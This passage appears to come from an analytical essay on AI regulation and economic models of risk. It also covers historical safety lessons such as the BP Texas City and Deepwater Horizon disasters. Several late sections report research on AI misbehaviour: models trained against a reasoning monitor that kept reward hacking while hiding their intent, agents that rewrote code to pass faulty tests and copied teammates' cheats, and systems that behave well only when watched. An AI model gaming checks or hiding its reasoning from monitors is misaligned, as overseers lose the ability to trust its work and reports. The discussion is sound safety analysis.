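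The White House accord leaves even more to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires, so a company could hire a firm that helped design its controls and ask it to examine only some of them. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and called it only "a start".

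Governments can make capture harder by choosing the auditors themselves, paying them from an industry-wide levy, and publishing their findings. Current federal practice is less open. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release the government's confidential framework for reviewing models under the June order. Exempting small developers, as the state laws largely do, also reduces the risk that rules will protect large companies from competition.

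### The cost of delay

Caution can also kill people. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half. Economists still argue about how much of the fall the law caused, since other countries also saw fewer new drugs, but some patients died waiting for medicines that already existed. Officials have a reason to be too slow, because the public blames them for a harmful drug they approved but seldom notices the patients a delayed drug would have saved. Protests by people with AIDS helped persuade the FDA to introduce faster approval for serious diseases.

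Delaying AI could have similar costs. Suppose a new model would be worth $100 billion a year more to society than the model it replaces. A 90-day review then costs about $25 billion, and a 30-day review about $8 billion. If the possible catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the longer review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point, and the shorter one if it lowers the chance by 0.08 points. Either reduction should be easy to achieve for a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but neither is possible for a model whose chance is only 0.01% to begin with. These figures support long reviews for the few most dangerous models and quick ones, or none, for the rest.

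A review that cannot find the danger only causes delay. Existing tests provide weak evidence about rare catastrophes, so the case for a longer review depends on what the regulator would do with the extra time.

### Rules that stop at a border

If one country regulates strictly, developers may move elsewhere. Suppose the world faces a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from frontier AI development, and one country hosts half of that development and creates half the risk. A strict rule cuts the danger from development at home by 80% but drives a quarter of that development abroad, where it remains as risky as before. The total chance falls to 0.7%, compared with 0.6% if nobody had moved. Relocation makes the rule less effective, but the world ends up more dangerous than it was without the rule only if the work becomes riskier in its new home, for instance because models are easier to steal there,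 or if the rule speeds up a race elsewhere.

Lawmakers can limit relocation by regulating sales as well as development. The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere that offer their models in the EU, and New York's law covers models deployed or operated in the state, wherever they were trained. Few large developers would give up those markets entirely, but they may withhold particular products. In 2024, Meta chose not to release a new model that could interpret images in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

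Sales rules may not protect a country from an AI model that escapes from a laboratory abroad, though. They protected Americans from thalidomide because a drug harms the people who take it, but an escaped model could harm people in countries that never allowed its sale. The worst risks therefore need an agreement between the main countries that develop AI, and a way to check that each is keeping to it.

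### Using rules and liability together

Shavell's argument for combining rules with liability is strongest when the firm and the regulator know about different dangers. The regulator can require the $5 billion precaution in the earlier example, which the threat of lawsuits alone would never lead the firm to buy. Suppose the firm's engineers also know of a $0.3 billion repair that would halve a 2% chance of a $50 billion accident. No rule requires the repair because no official has heard of it. But the firm could afford to pay for that accident, so under full liability the repair would reduce its expected damages by $0.5 billion, and the firm would buy it.

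A legal shield for firms that obey the rules would remove that incentive. SB 53 avoids this by making its duties additional to those under other laws. The law may also help victims in court, since a company that published a safety framework and then ignored it will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

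## Does adopting AI sooner teach more than waiting?

Officials who write rules before any harm occurs have to find out which uses of AI are dangerous. They can wait while researchers study the technology, or let people use it and watch what happens, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's iterative deployment. Economists have modelled both ways of learning, and their models imply very different speeds of adoption.

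### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some of the sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back.

Let μ be the probability, on present evidence, that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring, so μ falls:

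dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming (μ) starts at 20%. The yearly arrival rate (λ) is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. If nothing has happened, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The equation for μ does not include the number of sectors using the technology, so people learn just as quickly if nobody uses it.

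A sector should adopt the new technology when

N − O > μλη [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here O and N are what the sector would produce this year with the old and the new technology, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The probability that the sector could not switch back after a disaster is η. The disaster does damage worth d times the sector's output with the new technology, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

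The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster arrives this year and the sector cannot escape it. The bracket is the sector's loss in that case, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the damage beyond what the new technology still produces.

In the example, the old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and η is one half. In one sector, the damage would be three times output, and the new technology grows at 2.6% a year. After 35 years without a disaster, the new technology produces 23% more than the old one. The chance of a disaster that traps the sector is about 0.1% a year, but the loss would equal about 226 years of the sector's old output. The expected loss is therefore also about 23% of a year's output, so adoption is only just worthwhile.

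Sectors that could do little damage should adopt first, and the others should follow as μ falls and the new technology improves. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times output, and Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The other dates below also come from their formula.

| Years until adoption | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
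|---|---|---|
| First sector should adopt | 18 | 9 |
| Half of all sectors should have adopted | 35 | 48 |
| All sectors should have adopted | 43 | 59 |
| All sectors adopt if firms decide | 31 | 40 |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology should start earlier, because it soon produces more than the old one. But from about year 22, fewer sectors should be using it than would be using the slower-growing technology. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so harm rises faster in a sector that cannot stop using it. In the formula, a permanent loss counts for 71 times its current yearly size if the loss grows at 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8%. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

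This result assumes that the damage keeps growing forever and that nobody finds a remedy, which limits how widely it applies. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that when the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

Firms adopt too soon in this model because each replaces d with the damage it will bear itself. In the example, a firm bears only the square root of the damage, so if its sector would do damage equal to four times the sector's output, the firm counts only twice that output. All sectors then adopt 12 to 19 years too early (last row of the table). Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still earn money for social media companies, which is one reason Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes and limits that differ between sectors.

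### Learning by use

Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that the case for delay depends on how people learn about AI's harms. If they can discover those harms only by using AI, adopting it early reveals them sooner.

In a 2024 draft, Gans models this choice over two periods. Adopting AI everywhere brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The prior probability that AI is harmful is μ. Society chooses what share x of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it by the second period is also x, so full adoption always reveals whether AI is harmful, while no adoption reveals nothing.

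Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and society values the second period 0.9 times as much as the first (δ = 0.9). If nobody could learn anything, adopting AI would be worthwhile only when μ is below b/d, or 0.25.

Now suppose that people can learn from use and can undo adoption. Full adoption brings b in the first period, minus d with probability μ. Society carries on in the second period only if AI has proved harmless, which has probability 1 − μ. Early adoption therefore pays if

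b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

Rearranging gives

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/4.9 ≈ 0.39

Society should then accept a greater chance of harm than it would without learning, because it can stop after one bad period. The draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the highest acceptable chance of harm to 61%, but that denominator does not follow from the payoff. At 61%, early adoption would lose about 1.1 on average.

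If society cannot undo adoption, the limit is much lower. The last part of the economy to adopt in the first period gains b − μd at once, per unit of adoption. But if AI is harmful, that part will also suffer a net loss of d − b in the second period, when it could otherwise have stayed out. Adopting everywhere at once is therefore best only if b − μd is at least δμ(d − b), which gives

μ ≤ b/((1 + δ)d − δb) = 1/6.7 ≈ 0.15

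Above this limit, society does better by starting AI adoption in only part of the economy. If the prior is 0.20, the best starting share is about 69%. If the prior exceeds about 0.29, it is best never to adopt.

### Can a laboratory replace real use?

The two models disagree partly about whether people can discover a harm without adopting the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume they can. Gans calls this "lab learning", and his model can include it by giving a laboratory some chance of finding the harm while everyone waits.

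The table shows the expected value to society of adopting AI everywhere at once and of waiting one period for laboratory results. It uses the same benefit, damage and discount factor as before, with a 30% prior chance of harm. Never adopting is worth zero.

| Can society undo adoption? | Adopt everywhere at once | Wait, with a laboratory that finds half of harms | Wait, with a laboratory that finds 90% of harms |
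|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.43 | +0.23 | +0.55 |
| No | −0.38 | +0.23 | +0.55 |

When society can undo adoption, early use beats waiting unless laboratory tests would find the harm at least about three times in four. Waiting is better if adoption can't be undone, even when the tests are mediocre. People who disagree about how fast to adopt AI therefore often disagree about how good the tests are and how easily society can go back.

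Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs and building materials, because they behave in use much as they do in the test. He expects it to work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A trial of AI in a school might show that students lose motivation because the software can do their assignments, but end years before the benefits of personal tutoring appear. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once everybody uses it.

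*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, *Economic Policy*'s summary of the research, concludes that if nobody can learn during a pause, there is no option but to push forward "unless you are really worried". In its example, somebody who puts the chance of irreversible harm at 30% should not adopt at all, however little anyone would learn during a pause.

Tests can take place outside a laboratory. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a controlled trial, then use the results to choose whether to release or withdraw it. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that adopting a technology in a few sectors might teach people how to use it safely, though they leave this out of their model.

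In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm can deploy AI fully, wait, or pay for a limited pilot that shows how well AI suits its work. But such a pilot is designed to help the firm estimate its own profits. The results may not show harm to outsiders, and they would not show a danger that arises only after most firms have adopted AI.

### Can anyone go back?

How easily AI adoption can be reversed is partly a choice. A bank that leaves its lending decisions to AI can take them back within weeks if it keeps the staff who used to make them. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small experiments and institutions that make AI adoption easier to reverse. In his draft, he adds that governments could fund alternative AI designs, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant design proves harmful.

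Competition discourages firms from following this advice, because keeping staff in reserve costs money every year. Firms may therefore adopt AI quickly, which Gans's model supports only if harms are reversible, while cutting the staff they would need to reverse those harms.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use and learning by waiting in one model, in which society can slow a technology's growth but never reduce its scale. The firm in the model may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how fast the firm can scale up and adjusting that limit as evidence comes in. To set the limit, the regulator still needs evidence that arrives before the harm is complete.

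### When the first signal is the catastrophe

Both models assume that society survives a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the sectors that can switch back afterward do so, and the rest keep producing while they suffer damage. In Gans's model, society always reaches a second period. Both models also subtract the damage from output, so a large enough benefit can offset it.

These assumptions are reasonable for the harms the two models mainly address, such as disinformation, job losses and cyberattacks. Acemoglu and Lensman note that adding up output and damage in this way may be wrong for existential risk. Gans says in his draft that recent calls to slow AI mostly concern harms with precedents in recent history.

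Suppose instead that the first sign of danger is the permanent loss of human control. In the 30% example, being able to stop raised the value of early adoption from −0.38 to +0.43, a gain of 0.81. That entire gain comes from cases in which AI proves harmful and people then stop, so it disappears if they cannot stop. The damage would also be far larger than four times the benefit.

Smaller trials do not avoid this problem if they can reveal the danger only by causing the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, and that if it is, using it in half the economy has a 50% chance of triggering the catastrophe. The trial then has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. If nothing happens, people can lower their estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous from 30% to about 18%, but only after taking that 15% risk.

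We may also learn nothing by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's equation, 40 years without a disaster lower its probability from 20% to 3%, because a disaster, if one were coming, would probably have happened by then. But if the danger arises only when AI runs most important institutions, 40 years in which people ran them are no evidence of safety, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

Machine learning research faces the same difficulty. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies systems for which a single error may be irreparable. For example, a self-driving car can't make up for a deadly crash by driving better afterwards. Such a system should do nothing when it has too little evidence, even though acting would teach it more.

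### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a choice with no second chance. AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk h of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, where people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. Society should keep using AI as long as

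h × v ≤ 10%

If h is 1%, the left side starts at 6%, so using AI is worthwhile. But people value their lives more as they grow richer, so they should stop using it when v reaches 10. If h is 2%, the left side starts at 12%, so they should never use AI.

How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have a lot. Economists measure this with a number called γ.

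| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Years of AI use if the risk is 1% a year | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI use if the risk is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

In the first row, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Jones invented the 1% and 2% risks for illustration and stresses how sensitive the results are.

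Using AI and waiting to see what happens would barely help people tell a 1% annual risk of catastrophe from a 2% one. Suppose they at first think the two equally likely. Humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving ten years at the lower risk and an 82% chance at the higher one. Surviving the decade would therefore raise the probability that the risk is only 1% from 50% to just 52.5%. People could enjoy ten years of rapid growth and still have almost no idea whether they should have adopted AI.

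Jones also considers a single risk at the moment of adoption. Society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% if γ is 2, and up to 1.9% if γ is 3. If AI would also halve death rates from other causes, these limits rise to 29% and 26.5%, because longer lives compensate people for the risk of death much better than extra consumption does. Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the limits.

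People in this model cannot learn about the risk or reduce it, though Jones notes that delaying AI until safety work has made it less dangerous may be best. A later chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight.

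### What a delay has to produce

A delay can be valuable even if nobody learns how dangerous AI is, as long as researchers use the time to make it safer. The economist Li Gan models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Part of the danger comes from running existing models, and it continues during a pause. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model, and delaying an advance reduces that danger only if safety research makes progress in the meantime.

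In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. To keep the monthly risk under a chosen ceiling, researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if an AI company gave all its computing power to safety research. The company has at most 30 months before a rival might overtake it. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

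If research is somewhat more productive than that minimum, a company that does safety research first and then develops AI at the original pace can cut the risk to 8%, but its customers lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so these figures are only illustrative.

Experience so far gives some support for adopting AI early to learn from it. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. But the record would look the same if the worst danger appears only in systems more capable than any yet built, or only after institutions have handed far more control to AI. The record is evidence against a future catastrophe only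 if smaller failures with the same cause would have appeared first.

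## Do small failures come before large ones?

Small failures are usually much more common than large ones, so some of them will probably come first. How many depends on how quickly failures become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the chance that a failure is at least s times the minimum size is

s^(−α)

This is a power law with exponent α. The smaller α is, the larger the share of failures that are enormous. Suppose also that people have to see ten failures before they find the cause and fix it.

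| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a failure is at least 1,000 times the minimum size | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 32 |
| Chance of at least one that large among the first ten | 1% | 27% |
| Median size of the largest of the ten | 15 times the minimum | 220 times the minimum |

If α is 1, people will almost certainly get their ten lessons before a catastrophe, but if α is 0.5, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is about one in four.

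Ten failures are also too few to show which case applies, because an estimate of α from ten failures is typically off by about a third. If the estimate is 1 but the true value is 0.67, a failure at least 1,000 times the minimum size is about ten times as likely as people think.

### Why the cause has to be the same

Learning from small failures, even many of them, helps prevent a large one only if they share a cause with it. Krause, a safety specialist interviewed by The Safety Mag, compares a worker who falls off a railcar with one who bumps into somebody in a hallway. Both may end up with the same bruise, but only the fall could have killed the worker, and preventing hallway collisions does not prevent deaths from falls.

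Suppose a company's AI system causes 1,000 small failures a year, 990 by misreading documents and ten by exceeding its permissions. Only exceeding its permissions could cause a catastrophe. If the company fixes the document problem, its failures fall by 99% but its risk of catastrophe stays the same. Managers who watch the total will think the system has become much safer.

BP made a mistake of this kind at its oil refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, the liquid was 158 feet deep at 1.04 pm, while the control system showed 7.9 feet. Contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record when the liquid overflowed and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring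 180.

The board's 2007 report found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, which mostly concerns accidents such as falls. BP had neglected process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The board wrote that injury rates are "not a good indicator of process safety performance". An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, agreed, saying in a statement reported by CBS News that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its refineries were acceptably safe. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) warned its own sites that relying on injury data had given BP a false sense of confidence.

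Relevant small failures had happened too. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of the level gauge in more than three quarters of start-ups. The vent system that released the liquid had been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any BP database. A company plan written in the month of the explosion listed, among the main risks, that the site was not reporting all incidents because people feared the consequences.

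The same thing happened at sea five years later. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that the contractor Transocean operated for BP. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Executives had flown to the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on having had no injuries that caused anyone to miss work.

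The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) describes two near misses before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, reacted slowly to signs that oil and gas were entering a well. Some of the oil and gas reached the rig floor but did not catch fire. Transocean wrote up the lessons but did not effectively pass them on to crews outside the North Sea. On 8 March 2010, the Deepwater Horizon crew reacted slowly to a similar inflow. According to the report, BP's investigation looked only at the geology and at how to reduce lost drilling time.

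In both disasters, smaller failures with the same cause came first, which supports Wildavsky's faith in trial and error. But investigators who search a company's files after an explosion will nearly always find near misses, and they don't search the files of plants that never exploded. To find out whether small failures predict large ones, researchers have to compare sites that had disasters with sites that did not.

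### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

BP's faith in injury rates had a long history. In the 1930s, the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 industrial accidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many came to believe that the ratio was fixed and that all three levels had the same causes, so preventing minor injuries would prevent deaths in proportion.

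European accident statistics also form a rough pyramid, according to *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015). But this shape shows only that serious accidents are rarer, and it would look the same even if serious and minor accidents had completely different causes.

In American construction, the rate of non-fatal injuries fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the rate of deaths levelled off, so the ratio of injuries to deaths was not fixed. A former safety director at General Motors said in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the causes of workers' deaths there had nothing to do with sprains and strains, and that senior managers were hard to persuade of this because they believed in the triangle.

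Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, made the kind of comparison that accident investigations lack. They followed more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and asked whether one year's incidents predicted a death the next year. Larger mines have more incidents of every kind, so they allowed for hours worked and for the other types of incident:

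| Each additional incident in one year | Change in the odds of a death the next year |
|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | +37% |
| Injury that cost working days | No clear change |
| Injury that needed only medical treatment | No clear change |
| Reported incident with no injury | +2% |

Incidents that hurt nobody predicted later deaths, but ordinary injuries, the ones most companies count, did not. This is perhaps because about three quarters of the incidents that hurt nobody were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. Some mines may be more dangerous than others in every way, so the study does not prove that preventing one near miss would prevent a later death.

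*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same* compared 38 construction incidents: 13 minor injuries, 13 deaths or serious injuries, and 12 near misses that could have killed. Safety experts judged what had gone wrong in each case without knowing how it had ended. A physical safeguard was missing in every serious case and every near miss, but in only one minor case. The experts found no significant difference in causes between the near misses and the serious cases.

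This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study defined a near miss as an incident in which such a safeguard was missing. The result for work plans does not depend on that definition. Workers lacked an adequate plan or did not follow one in 12 of the 13 serious cases, 9 of the 12 near misses and 3 of the 13 minor cases. The sample is too small to rule out moderate differences between near misses and serious accidents. A 2015 Dutch study by Bellamy found that fatal and serious non-fatal accidents of the same type had the same causes, though in different proportions.

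Heinrich's critics are right that counting minor injuries is a poor way to predict deaths. Some smaller failures warn of deaths, as his defenders argue, but only those that involve the same hazard. A chatbot's factual errors are probably weak evidence about the risk of losing control of institutions to AI. An agent getting around a restriction is much stronger evidence, even if it does no damage.

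### Three ways the warning can fail

Smaller failures may give no warning if damage jumps at a threshold. Suppose ten identical power stations each run at 80% of capacity. If one or two fail, the rest can carry the load and no customer notices. If a third fails, the remaining seven would have to run at 114% of capacity, so they shut down and everyone loses power. No blackout would be recorded before the total one. The population in the biological model of harvesting was also still sizeable just before its sudden extinction.

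People can see such a danger coming by measuring how much reserve is left rather than how much damage has occurred. The power company can count the stations out of service, and a bank can count the employees who could still make lending decisions without AI. But they can tell whether the reserve is enough only if they suspect that there is a threshold and know roughly where it is.

Growing capability can also make small failures less likely to come before large ones. Suppose ten failures happen each year, α is 1, and a catastrophe is any failure at least 1,000 times as large as the smallest one today. If AI's power stays the same, the chance of a catastrophe within five years is about 5%. If the size of every failure doubles each year, because AI systems become more capable and control more, the chance is about 27%.

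Defenders of early deployment can reply that wider use also reveals faults faster. But repairs take time, so this reply is strongest if use can expand only as experience accumulates, as it would under the adjustable limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose.

A repair can remove the visible errors and leave their cause. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites an example from AI training that involves reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in an automated check to pass it without doing the task. Researchers found that a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. They then trained models to satisfy the monitor as well. Under strong training, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention to do so.

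Developers can guard against repairs that only hide cheating by keeping one check that isn't used in the repair, much as StrongDM kept its test scenarios outside the codebase. If results improve on the check used in the repair but not on the separate one, the repair has probably only hidden the problem. The separate check helps only if it can detect the cheating in its new form.

### Agents that behave well alone

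Some systems behave well only while they are few or closely watched. Vaid ran 17 experiments on AI agents, about 20,000 in all, that could see one another's work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

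When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents who later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated too. Testing only single agents would have revealed a small failure with the same cause, but would have underestimated this last rate about thirteenfold.

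Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% in the same time when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

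In a separate experiment, warnings worked much better before one agent's cheat had been accepted and, in effect, become the team's normal practice. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

This kind of failure spread beyond the agent that started it, but the spread had limits. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. That difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

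Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and most began with a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even in 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating would start or spread in a real company.

The experiments also suggest testing agents in groups before anyone relies on groups of them. That is harder if a system can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in the test. There is still good reason to expect some warning, because such a system has to judge when it can misbehave successfully, and weaker systems are likely to misjudge this often and be caught. But thousands of copies of one model may all make the same judgement, so the first mistake could be very large, and the absence of earlier attempts would not show that the model was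 safe.

### Harm that looks like progress

AI can also make small failures rarer and the worst failures larger. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay for a Cambridge risk prize, argues that this happens when employees all defer to the same AI system, because each makes fewer mistakes but they all make them at the same time.

If people make n decisions, each with a chance p of being wrong, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the number of errors is

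np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions a quarter. Without AI, 10% are wrong and the errors are independent. The firm averages 100 errors a quarter, and a quarter two standard deviations worse than average has about 119. With AI, only 6.2% are wrong, but the errors have a correlation of 0.05. The average falls to 62, but a quarter two standard deviations worse now has about 171. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in ordinary quarters.

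Hatmi simulates an organisation of 200 employees and finds that AI cuts average errors by 38% but raises losses in the worst 1% of quarters by 56%. Productivity rises by 54%, so managers see a clear success.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Hatmi assumes that 8% of quarters are crises, a figure taken from IT project failures. In each crisis, the AI system becomes less reliable just as an outside shock strikes. The errors follow a model that banks use for simultaneous loan defaults. The link between a varied workforce and independent errors comes from laboratory experiments, not from firms. Hatmi presents the simulation as a stress test, not a forecast, and thinks that firms have not yet adopted AI widely enough for such crises to appear.

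Even on these assumptions, a firm that survived would probably learn within three years that its average results were misleading. With crises in 8% of quarters, it has about a 63% chance of at least one in that time. The simulation shows how good average results can hide a growing danger, but not that the first sign of that danger would be a catastrophe.

A loss of skill may give less warning, because it is too gradual for anyone to call it a failure. In Hatmi's simulation, employees' accuracy on tasks that AI does badly falls from 59% to 49% over five years, or about half a percentage point a quarter. Real-world evidence is more limited, but Hatmi cites an observational study of endoscopists who became less skilled after working with AI support. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be just as easy to miss.

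The best reply is that slow harm leaves time to measure it. A firm can have employees record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, which keeps them in practice and shows how good they still are. In Hatmi's simulation, this removes more than half of the added worst-case risk but lowers the rate of work by 12%. A firm under pressure from faster rivals may not accept the slowdown. Somebody also has to decide in advance how much lost skill is too much, because no accident will show when that limit has been reached.

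### What survivors cannot have seen

A long record without a catastrophe is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that left no observers. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate such risks.

In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 2,000 planets like Earth. About 1,000 have the eruption, and people survive on 100 of them. People also survive on the 1,000 planets without an eruption. Only 100 of the 1,100 planets with survivors, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no survivors would ever find one in their past, however common eruptions were.

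Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that survival is evidence that the danger is low. Suppose people look back on 11 such periods, find one eruption, and ask whether the chance of eruption per period is 50% or one in 11, the frequency they observe. Given that they survived, finding one eruption favours the higher chance by about four to one. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower chance, so the combined evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to one.

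Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have survived whatever happened here. The Martian has almost the same evidence as the people on Earth, so both should reach the same estimate. Part of this argument is controversial, because philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. But it is a strong objection to the claim that survivors can learn nothing from a safe history.

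For AI, the dispute matters less than how short the record is. Ćirković and colleagues apply their argument mainly to natural hazards, and note that we can usually learn little about man-made ones from deep history. Even if Thomas is right, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only a constant yearly risk above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

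## Do firms act on small failures?

A small failure that is an early sign of a larger one protects society only if people respond by changing what they do. Somebody has to notice the failure, find its cause and change the practice behind it. The firm then has to keep the change while rivals move faster without it.

If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, only 41% of warnings lead to a lasting change (0.8^4). Three warnings would then give a 79% chance of at least one lasting change, but only if their outcomes are independent. A firm that drops every costly safeguard as soon as a competitor overtakes it will make no lasting change, however many warnings it gets.

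### Learning from rockets that failed

Some of the best evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from spaceflight. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. Earlier research had found that organisations improve with experience, but not whether they learn more from successes or failures. Madsen and Desai found that the launch organisations learned more from failures and retained those lessons longer. How much they learned from a failure also depended on its size and on their earlier experience.

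The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes rocket launches as a field where failures are "high profile and hard to conceal". Organisations can therefore complete the first of the four steps, noticing the failure, without searching for it. Governments also pay for many launches and often keep paying after a failure that would bankrupt an ordinary firm. The study is therefore good evidence about organisations that survive an obvious failure, but weaker evidence about firms whose failures are easy to miss.

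NASA reacted very differently to two failures with the same cause. In October 2002, foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and hit one of its boosters. The mission went ahead normally, and NASA kept flying shuttles. In January 2003, foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. Within months, investigators had gone through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. No shuttle flew again until July 2005.

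### When a near miss looks like a success

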